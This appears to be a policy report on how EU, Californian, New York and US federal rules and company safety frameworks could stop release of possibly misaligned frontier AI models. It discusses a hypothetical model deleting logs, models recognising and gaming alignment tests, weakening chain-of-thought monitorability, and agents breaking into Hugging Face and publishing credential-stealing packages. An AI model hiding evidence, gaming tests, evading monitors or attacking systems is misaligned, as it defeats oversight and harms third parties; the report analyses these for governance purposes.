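Suppose a model turns out to be very good at hacking. Its developer satisfies the safety rule by adding filters, screening customers and tightening security. During testing, the model also twice deleted logs that would have shown how it completed a task, and the developer can't tell whether this was a quirk of one test environment or a general tendency. Doubt about alignment ordinarily takes this form. A rule based only on computation or capability would impose the same requirements whether or not anyone found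 the missing logs.

The gap between how safety rules treat misuse and misalignment is narrower in practice than on paper, because companies do respond to misalignment when they see it. OpenAI's announcement about Astra covered alignment and monitoring as well as misuse, but the stronger safeguards became compulsory because of the model's hacking skill. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that hacking was the only capability that triggered safeguards against misalignment. The framework had no threshold for how often a model carries out attacks that nobody asked for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra did this more often than its predecessors in simulations.

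### Where alignment does appear

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the code and SB 53, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names misalignment as a possible cause. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Of the rules in force, this requirement comes closest to making alignment a condition of release, though the developer makes the first judgment about its own model.

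The code also tells signatories to sort models into tiers by capability, and lets them consider what a model tends to do. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control follow that pattern. A model is in the second tier if it performs complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In the third tier, it outperforms the best experts, and no monitoring can reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. Because these tiers are based on what a model can do, one that could deceive its overseers but never does is in the same tier as one that deceives them regularly. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

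SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess that risk. A developer must also tell the state, normally within 15 days, if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The exemption is sensible, because researchers should be free to provoke bad behaviour, but it leaves out much of the evidence a developer is likely to have before release. The law requires only a report when a model does this, so the developer may keep selling it.

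Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) ties its misalignment provision partly to how people use a system. The provision covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. When the provision applies, the developer should make "a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage" that would make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

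The word "should" makes this standard a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will, on the grounds that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Whatever its rivals do, the company promises to publish a report every three to six months on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. Its chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the assessment is good enough.

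OpenAI went further in August, at least for training. "We now require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training," the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered such evidence. Doubt about alignment delayed a model in this case and again in September, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI did not state how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell when the trigger no longer applies.

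Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a misalignment section to its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025 and described the approach as exploratory. The threshold is again an ability. A model reaches it when it can reason about its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Google's policy that when a model reaches an alert threshold, the relevant internal councils review and approve a response plan. The response therefore depends on who sits on those councils.

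### Who has to prove what

Every trigger needs a default for cases where the evidence is unclear. A rule can allow a developer to release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or it can prohibit release until the developer shows that the model is safe. The choice doesn't matter when the evidence is overwhelming either way. But it determines whether the model that deleted its logs can be released, because nobody can show that model to be either dangerous or safe.

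The default also affects how hard developers look for problems. If only proof of danger can stop a release, a company that runs fewer alignment tests finds fewer problems and ships sooner. If the company has to show that its agent is safe, missing evidence counts against it, so it has a reason to run the tests.

Other industries usually show that a system is safe with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that the system is safe enough to release for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage AI companies to write safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A safety case has an advantage over a list of tests because it has to explain why the tests are good evidence, so a critic can challenge a particular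 step in the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has much of this structure. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to commit sabotage. It first set out what one should expect before testing, given its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it would be to produce a research model that was coherently or subtly misaligned. It then reported its test results, which showed no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals but some misalignment limited to particular contexts. A reader who doubts the claim about training incentives can work out how much of the argument holds without it.

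OpenAI wants such documents to cover training as well. In September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

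Some of OpenAI's practices already require precautions unless the company can show they aren't needed. It has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule that out. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. The model's behaviour triggers this rule, but the rule stops a run that is already under way, and other people decide whether to release the model.

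One objection to putting the burden on developers is that nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is aligned. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that developers can't guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. A rule that required proof would therefore in effect ban every capable model, including many that would have done a great deal of good and no harm.

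A safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable in a stated use, which a developer can do without proving that the model is aligned. The developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it runs where it can't reach anything important, or that monitors would catch dangerous behavior in time. Under Anthropic's policy, early safety cases may rest mainly on what a model can't do. It is hard to see why a company should release a powerful agent with wide access if it can offer neither one of these arguments nor good evidence of alignment.

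This reply is convincing for most systems in use today, but it gets weaker as models improve. The argument that a model is too weak to cause harm will fail first. The argument that overseers can monitor it will fail next, and is already weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability, meaning how well overseers can identify things such as whether a model's actions will cause harm, as a core part of the company's safety cases. The study used two rough indicators of monitorability, which were how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers concluded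 that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Government testers found much the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's December report, concludes from pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. As they weaken, safety cases will have to rely more on direct evidence of alignment, which is the hardest kind to get. A strict rule would then block more and more releases, and the pressure to relax it would grow.

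At the start of December OpenAI suggested combining a measurable trigger with a demand for evidence. Under the plan, as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help determine when a model had reached a threshold, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. The choice of perplexity makes some sense, because it is easy to measure and OpenAI's own study linked better scores to more reasoning that monitors can't read. But the company left open where the first threshold should be and what would count as passing.

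### What a passed test is worth

A finding about alignment is only as reliable as the test behind it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the systems that reach a regulator are misaligned, and that an alignment test detects 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the aligned ones.

Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are misaligned. The test flags 60 of these and 45 of the sound systems. The other 895 pass, and 40 of them are misaligned. A system that passes therefore has about a 4.5% chance of being misaligned, a little less than half the 10% chance before the test.

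Now suppose the models have learned to recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 20% of the misaligned ones. It misses 80 of the 100, and the share of misaligned systems among those that pass rises to about 8.6%, close to the 10% the regulator started with.

| Out of 1,000 systems | Test catches 60% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and flagged | 60 | 20 |
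| Misaligned and passed | 40 | 80 |
| Sound and flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Sound and passed | 855 | 855 |
| Misaligned share of those that passed | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Misaligned share of those flagged | 57% | 31% |

In the last row, a system flagged by the better test is more likely misaligned than not, while one flagged by the worse test is probably sound. A developer who wants to release a system flagged by the worse test can therefore fairly argue that the result is probably a false alarm. Test recognition thus weakens rules that stop releases when danger is shown, as well as rules that allow them when safety is shown.

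A regulator that would tolerate a 1% chance of misalignment could not accept a pass from either version. To meet that limit with the same 10% starting point and false-alarm rate, the test would have to catch more than 91% of misaligned systems. If the results were independent, passing the 60% test twice would reduce the risk to about 1.9%. But a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again, so the second pass may add very little.

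Nobody knows the catch rate for a frontier model. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately training models to misbehave and seeing how many their tests catch, but a model that became misaligned by accident may hide it differently. If the rate falls from 60% to 20% without anyone noticing, the developer will still believe that a pass leaves a risk of 4.5%, when the real figure is almost twice as high. AISI's report is more about monitoring agents at work than testing them before release, but the two problems are related because an agent that can hide its reasoning can also work out, undetected, that it is probably being tested.

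## What public authorities can do to stop a release

A worrying test result can stop a release only if somebody has the authority to act on it. Suppose a developer decides to sell the model from the previous section that twice deleted logs during testing. In the EU, the European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, though it had not used that power by early December 2026 and would face several legal difficulties in doing so. American officials have no power written for this purpose, but they could fine the developer for breaking its own promises or withholding information, or try to stretch a general consumer-protection law to cover the case.

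### The European procedure

The AI Act lets a developer put a model on sale without prior approval, once it has notified the European Commission and dealt with the systemic risks itself. A Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026) confirms that those risks include loss of control, so officials may look into doubts about alignment. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a note for companies, the Commission calls informal dialogue the first tool of choice of its AI Office, the department that supervises these models. The office keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

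The formal powers begin with requests for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the Commission can demand a developer's safety documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers do not settle the matter, *Article 92* lets the AI Office examine the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the access the Commission can demand, which includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the servers it runs on, and can extend to everything the developer's own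 employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the testers' activity. That matters for alignment tests because a developer who saw the questions could train the next model to pass them, although it does not help when a model recognises a test unaided.

Until August the Commission had to rely on voluntary cooperation. When it wanted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its spokesperson could only promise that once the new powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

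Under *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition of its own and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher step. A developer can also avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the case.

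Because all this could take months, the July regulation adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including orders that keep a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning evidence strong enough to justify acting before a full investigation. No other power in force in Europe or the United States comes as close to letting an official stop a release because of doubts about a model's alignment.

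Doubt alone would still not be enough, because a developer can have a model of uncertain alignment without infringing the Act. It infringes the Act if it releases the model without properly assessing the risk of losing control of it. With the log-deleting model, the Commission would therefore examine the developer's own risk assessment. It would have a good case if the developer had ignored the deleted logs, but a much weaker one if the developer had investigated them honestly and reached a conclusion that the Commission's experts found too optimistic. A firm that sincerely believes its model is safe will usually be in the stronger position, and the deployment premise is mostly about firms that sincerely believe this but are mistaken.

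It is also unclear whether the Commission can act before launch. LawAI, a legal think tank, mentions a reading in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* on which developers must comply from the start of development but the Commission can enforce the rules only after launch. The July regulation's wording about keeping a model off the market suggests that the Commission can act earlier, but the courts have not settled the question. Waiting for launch may allow only a few days of use if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but if anyone can download the weights, a recall would be too late to retrieve the copies.

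*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

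### The first test in Europe

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about how they handle those risks.

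OpenAI and Anthropic then got requests about the summer's break-ins. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report of 14 October cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That question goes beyond the break-ins and shows that officials are willing to use the Act to ask about alignment.

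On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations. By 6 December it had not opened them. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, Stanciuc reported. In November three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell had urged EU leaders to go further, up to fines and removal from the market if necessary. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

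The Commission's record with social media suggests that it can open a case quickly but takes a long time to finish one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. It fined nobody in the first year and did not fine X until December 2025. Christoph argues that the early investigations still changed how platforms behaved, because companies that had treated compliance as a formality saw that officials were serious. But AI companies replace their best models every few months, so two years is a long time to wait for a penalty.

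### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Before the Commission can punish anyone for the break-ins, it may have to win a dispute over whether Article 2, which limits what the Act covers, exempts them. Article 2 exempts models that developers create and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Recital 25, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, confirms that the second exemption includes work on future products.

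The companies can argue that the Act does not apply because their agents broke out during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers agree, while Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

The exemption for scientific research probably won't help the companies much. Frontier developers build most of their models to sell or to use in their business, and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reads the words "sole purpose" narrowly. The exemption for testing is a more serious obstacle for the Commission. It could argue that an agent attacking a company's live servers is operating in real-world conditions, but that phrase more naturally describes a trial that a developer means to run outside the laboratory, and no developer meant to run one here.

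The Commission has a better argument in OpenAI's case. An internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI put Sol on sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's role brings the incident within the Act's reporting rules, and that a proper report must also cover the internal model. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if only the internal model had taken part.

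A developer could keep its most worrying models out of the Commission's reach by not selling them, even though an unsold model can be just as dangerous. If the courts read the exemption for testing broadly, officials may have no power over a model while most of the evidence about its alignment is emerging, though they could still demand that evidence once the model went on sale.

Officials also have to find out about incidents. The Act requires developers to report serious ones, but its definition of a serious incident dates from a draft that dealt with finished products. It covers death and serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Since "property" seems to mean physical objects, a break-in that damages only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, add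 serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but, according to LawAI, did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release. If a large developer fails to publish what the law requires, follow its own safety framework or report an incident, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

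The duty to follow the framework is the closest the law comes to restraining a release. If a company promised in its framework never to sell a model that showed unexplained deception in testing, and then sold the log-deleting model, it would break the law. But the company writes the framework, so it can make a vaguer promise, or change the promise and publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

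California may also know too little to act. LawAI points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve physical harm or, in one case, at least $1 billion of damage. The fourth, deception by a model, depends on the developer's judgment of how much the risk has risen. A report need only contain a date, a reason, a note on whether the incident involved internal use, and a brief description. SB 53 does not let the emergency services office that receives the report order a technical investigation. LawAI wants developers to report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. It also wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony. The case for reporting observable events is strong because whether an agent left its test environment is much harder to dispute than whether risk has "materially increased".

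The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have been the only American law that made it illegal to release a frontier model because it was too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law drops the prohibition and largely follows California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These provisions apply from 1 January 2027.

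### Federal powers written for other purposes

The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic rest on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is much older than the AI industry. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A company might well be acting deceptively if it advertised a model as trustworthy while holding test results that showed the model deceiving its operators.

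The agency can ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or is about to, so in theory it could stop a launch. It would have to convince a judge that an unreleased product was likely to harm consumers, using evidence mostly from the developer. It has had more success in reversing deployments. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, but by then the system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. A company can also avoid a charge of deception by disclosing the problem. If the developer of the log-deleting model described the deletions in its launch documents, the agency would have to show that selling the model was unfair, which is harder than showing deception.

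Prosecutors could use the federal law against computer hacking. LawAI sees a plausible argument for applying it to the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems, but courts would first have to decide what it means for a company to intend something its agent did. The law would also apply only after a break-in.

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the resulting exclusion, and the majority held that the law required no bad intent on the company's part. LawAI thinks the court misread the statute, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The Pentagon did not act out of doubt about Claude's alignment, but on the majority's reading, a department could probably also exclude a model it thought unreliable.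 The exclusion would cover only the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it, so the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

### What Congress might add

Several proposals, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would give federal officials more direct powers. Another bill, introduced by the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A daily fine has an advantage over a single one because it grows until the violation ends.

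Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would protect developers from officials who act on a hunch or a grudge, and a judge would hear both sides before anyone lost a product. But officials who knew only about the deleted logs could not show that the model was about to do something catastrophic, because nobody would know what it was going to do. The developer could therefore deploy the model until officials had something close to proof of the danger.

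### Fines and revenue

A fine raises L, the loss the developer expects if things go wrong. The table shows the maximum fine for a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Rule | Maximum fine | For this developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
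| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| Schatz–Warner bill (proposed) | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million for one violation lasting a year | 0.18% |

The company would earn enough to pay California's maximum fine in about ten and a half minutes. It would have to commit 1,500 separate violations for its California fines to match what the Commission could demand for one. The state fines may still embarrass a company, and a court case can bring out documents, but the fines are too small to change a decision about a flagship model.

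The European fine gives a developer a reason to delay a release, but it is often too small to change the decision. The hypothetical firm in the report's first section stood to gain $5 billion from releasing at once and expected to lose $1 billion. If it had revenue of $50 billion and was certain to pay the full fine, its expected loss would rise to $2.5 billion and it would still release. If it put the chance of paying at one in three, the fine would add only $0.5 billion to its expected loss. The maximum fine exceeds $5 billion only for companies with revenue above about $167 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, is one of them, and Christoph calculates that 3% of its turnover would be more than €9 billion. Most of that turnover comes from advertising, so the rule is harsher on a conglomerate than on a company that sells only AI. The rule is also lenient towards fast-growing companies, because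 the fine is based on the previous year's revenue. A developer whose revenue has tripled since then can be fined at most 1% of what it earns now.

An order to withdraw the model is a more serious threat because it would stop European sales while it was in force, which would also reduce B, the gain from releasing.

### Should a developer need a licence?

A licence would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to satisfy an official before release. Jackson, writing the day after news broke that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra, called it "negligent and naive" to let any private company decide whether each more capable model is safe enough. Companies are under pressure to release because the best model on the market makes money, and some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic over the delay. Jackson expected the pressure to be stronger on companies that are behind,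 such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. A licence would ease that pressure because each company would know that its rivals also had to wait for approval.

Officials make mistakes too. If the best available test misses 80% of misaligned models, a licensing office that relies on it will approve most of them, and customers may then trust those models more than they should. Licensing still helps if officials run their own tests, because a misaligned model would then have to get past both the developer and officials who have nothing to gain from the sale. If officials only read the developer's results, they will make the same mistakes as the developer.

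Delay does harm when a model could speed up medical research or find flaws in software before criminals do. Supporters of review can reply that most of those benefits would arrive only a little late, whereas the loss Carlsmith worries about would be permanent. That reply is good if a review takes several weeks but poor if it takes two years. A statutory deadline would help, but legislators would have to decide what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming the office with documents, while automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing.

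Industry or politicians could capture a licensing office, making it serve their interests instead of the public's. Large companies can afford the paperwork and supply most of the experts, so the rules may end up keeping smaller rivals out. Revenue thresholds like California's reduce this danger, as do conflict-of-interest rules. Under the July regulation, for example, when the Commission appoints outside evaluators, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

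Political capture is harder to prevent. LawAI reports that a federal judge in California found that the Trump administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. A government that controlled licences could punish a company much more quietly, by requiring further tests. Since 2023, China has required public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and much of that assessment is about political content. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing quick appeals to a court would limit abuse but not rule it out, because officials need discretion to act on a doubt, and a vindictive government could use that same discretion to punish a company.

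Governments have few experts. The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph notes that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Still, Britain's AI Security Institute caught GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations, including attacks on targets that the model had described as real. A government can evidently hire people able to find such behaviour, but Britain has not given the institute the power to block a release.

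*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a lighter system that would build expertise first. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and disclose, in confidence, how they had trained and tested them and what risks they knew about. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. If officials learned of a serious enough risk, they could suspend the registration, and customers in the country would have to stop using the model, even if its developer was abroad.

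Registration would avoid most of the delay, because a developer could launch without waiting for approval. But the log-deleting model could still go on sale unless officials read the disclosure and suspended the model at once. Registration would be more useful when evidence appears later, for example when one developer finds a dangerous tendency that its rivals have not tested for. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply to models that a company uses only internally. Legislators would also have to decide how much evidence a suspension requires. If they demanded proof of imminent catastrophe, officials could rarely suspend a model whose alignment was merely in doubt.

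## Where the rules do not reach

If the European Commission ordered the developer of the log-deleting model to withdraw it, the developer would have to stop selling it in the EU. It could still sell the model in the United States or Japan, and its own engineers could still use it. If it had published the weights, people in dozens of countries might already have copies.

Carlsmith's argument covers the whole world, so a rule counts against the deployment premise only if it prevents a deployment. A rule that moves the deployment to another country, or confines it to the developer's own offices, leaves the premise almost intact. An agent that would have sought power in one country would probably seek it in another, but moving the deployment can still do some good, because the agent may reach fewer sensitive systems and researchers get longer to find the fault.

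### Releasing in another country

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that stricter rules don't apply to it. An AI developer could launch first in a permissive country, skip a strict one, or move its work abroad.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation. Meta held back most often, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. In 2024, for example, it decided not to offer Europeans a Llama model that could handle video, audio and images, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. It released the same model elsewhere under an open licence.

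In these cases regulation shifted deployments but did not prevent them. Most of it concerned personal data, particularly its use in training, and had little to do with alignment. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but their data end before the Commission could enforce the Act against these developers. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

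The study measures European delays against American launches. If a company had cancelled a model everywhere because of a European rule, the study would not have detected it.

American chip controls provide the clearest case of companies moving the work itself. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to close the gap, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. Rules about alignment have probably not yet burdened any developer enough to make a similar move worthwhile.

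### When a strict rule spreads

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive warned that the company might leave the EU if the rules there were too strict (Reuters, cited in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). OpenAI stayed, and later wrote a single safety framework to satisfy both the European code of practice and California's law.

When a market is too large to abandon and separate versions of a product cost too much, companies follow that market's strict rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It applies only partly to frontier models. A developer trains a model once and uses the same weights in every country, so a European rule about training or testing also benefits people in Brazil. Release is much easier to vary by country, since a company can refuse European customers.

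Suppose the hypothetical firm from the first section, which gains $5 billion by releasing now, would get a quarter of that gain, $1.25 billion, from Europe. If European officials demand $50 million of extra tests, the firm pays for them, and every customer gets the tested model. If officials tell the firm to wait, it can wait in Europe alone and keep the other $3.75 billion, well above its expected loss of $1 billion. An order confined to Europe would make the firm hold back everywhere only if Europe supplied more than 80% of the gain.

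The Brussels effect should therefore spread duties that cost companies little money, such as testing and publishing documents, much further than a duty not to deploy. OpenAI's framework fits that prediction, though one document is weak evidence. The Brussels effect also faces opposing pressure. Abiri cites an article on a "Washington effect", in which the American government pushes its allies to loosen their rules, and a paper's prediction that AI regulation will stay largely fragmented, with only occasional harmonisation.

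### Weights that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Users can also remove its safeguards (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). A rule that stops a company from selling a closed model may therefore achieve little if another developer soon publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

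The best open models trail the best closed models by several months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many tests. The gap was longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months in August.

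Open models may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, and private tests remove much of that advantage.

Suppose a regulator blocks a closed model for a year because of doubts about its alignment. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, people could download a model with similar abilities for the second half of that year. That model would have been trained separately, so it might be better or worse aligned than the blocked one. Anyone who downloads the weights can decide to deploy the model, and can retrain it first, which some will do carelessly. So even if the published model were well aligned, nobody could ensure that every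 copy stayed that way.

The European Union's AI Act provides for recalls, which it defines as any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once users have it. Withdrawal is a milder step that keeps a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is easy when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off.

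A recall of open weights could only be a set of partial measures. The Commission could make the developer delete the official copy, sites that host models could remove theirs, and a law like the one Hadfield proposes could forbid businesses to use the model. Together these would end most respectable uses, but they would not reach a copy on a private server. The developer also couldn't write to every owner, as a carmaker does, because nobody keeps a register of copies. Only an order issued before the weights are published would reliably prevent deployment, if the Commission can act that early.

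### Agents that stay inside the company

The Hugging Face break-in, carried out mostly by an internal OpenAI model, is the best-documented case of harm from a model that a licence for public releases would not have covered.

A misaligned agent is also well placed to gain influence when its developer uses it internally. An agent that helps with AI research may have access to training code, the tests its successor must pass, and the security systems meant to contain it. If it tampers with any of these, the damage can carry over into models the company sells. Anthropic's uncertainty about how much AI research Claude Opus 4.6 could automate suggests that this sort of access is no longer far off.

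The main laws treat a developer's own use of a model much more lightly than a sale.

| Law | Model offered to the public | Model that only its developer uses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, with withdrawal as a last resort | Largely exempt if the use is purely internal, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Information published at release, plus incident reports | Risk assessment, with summaries sent to the state |
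| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Security assessment and filing before launch | Exempt |

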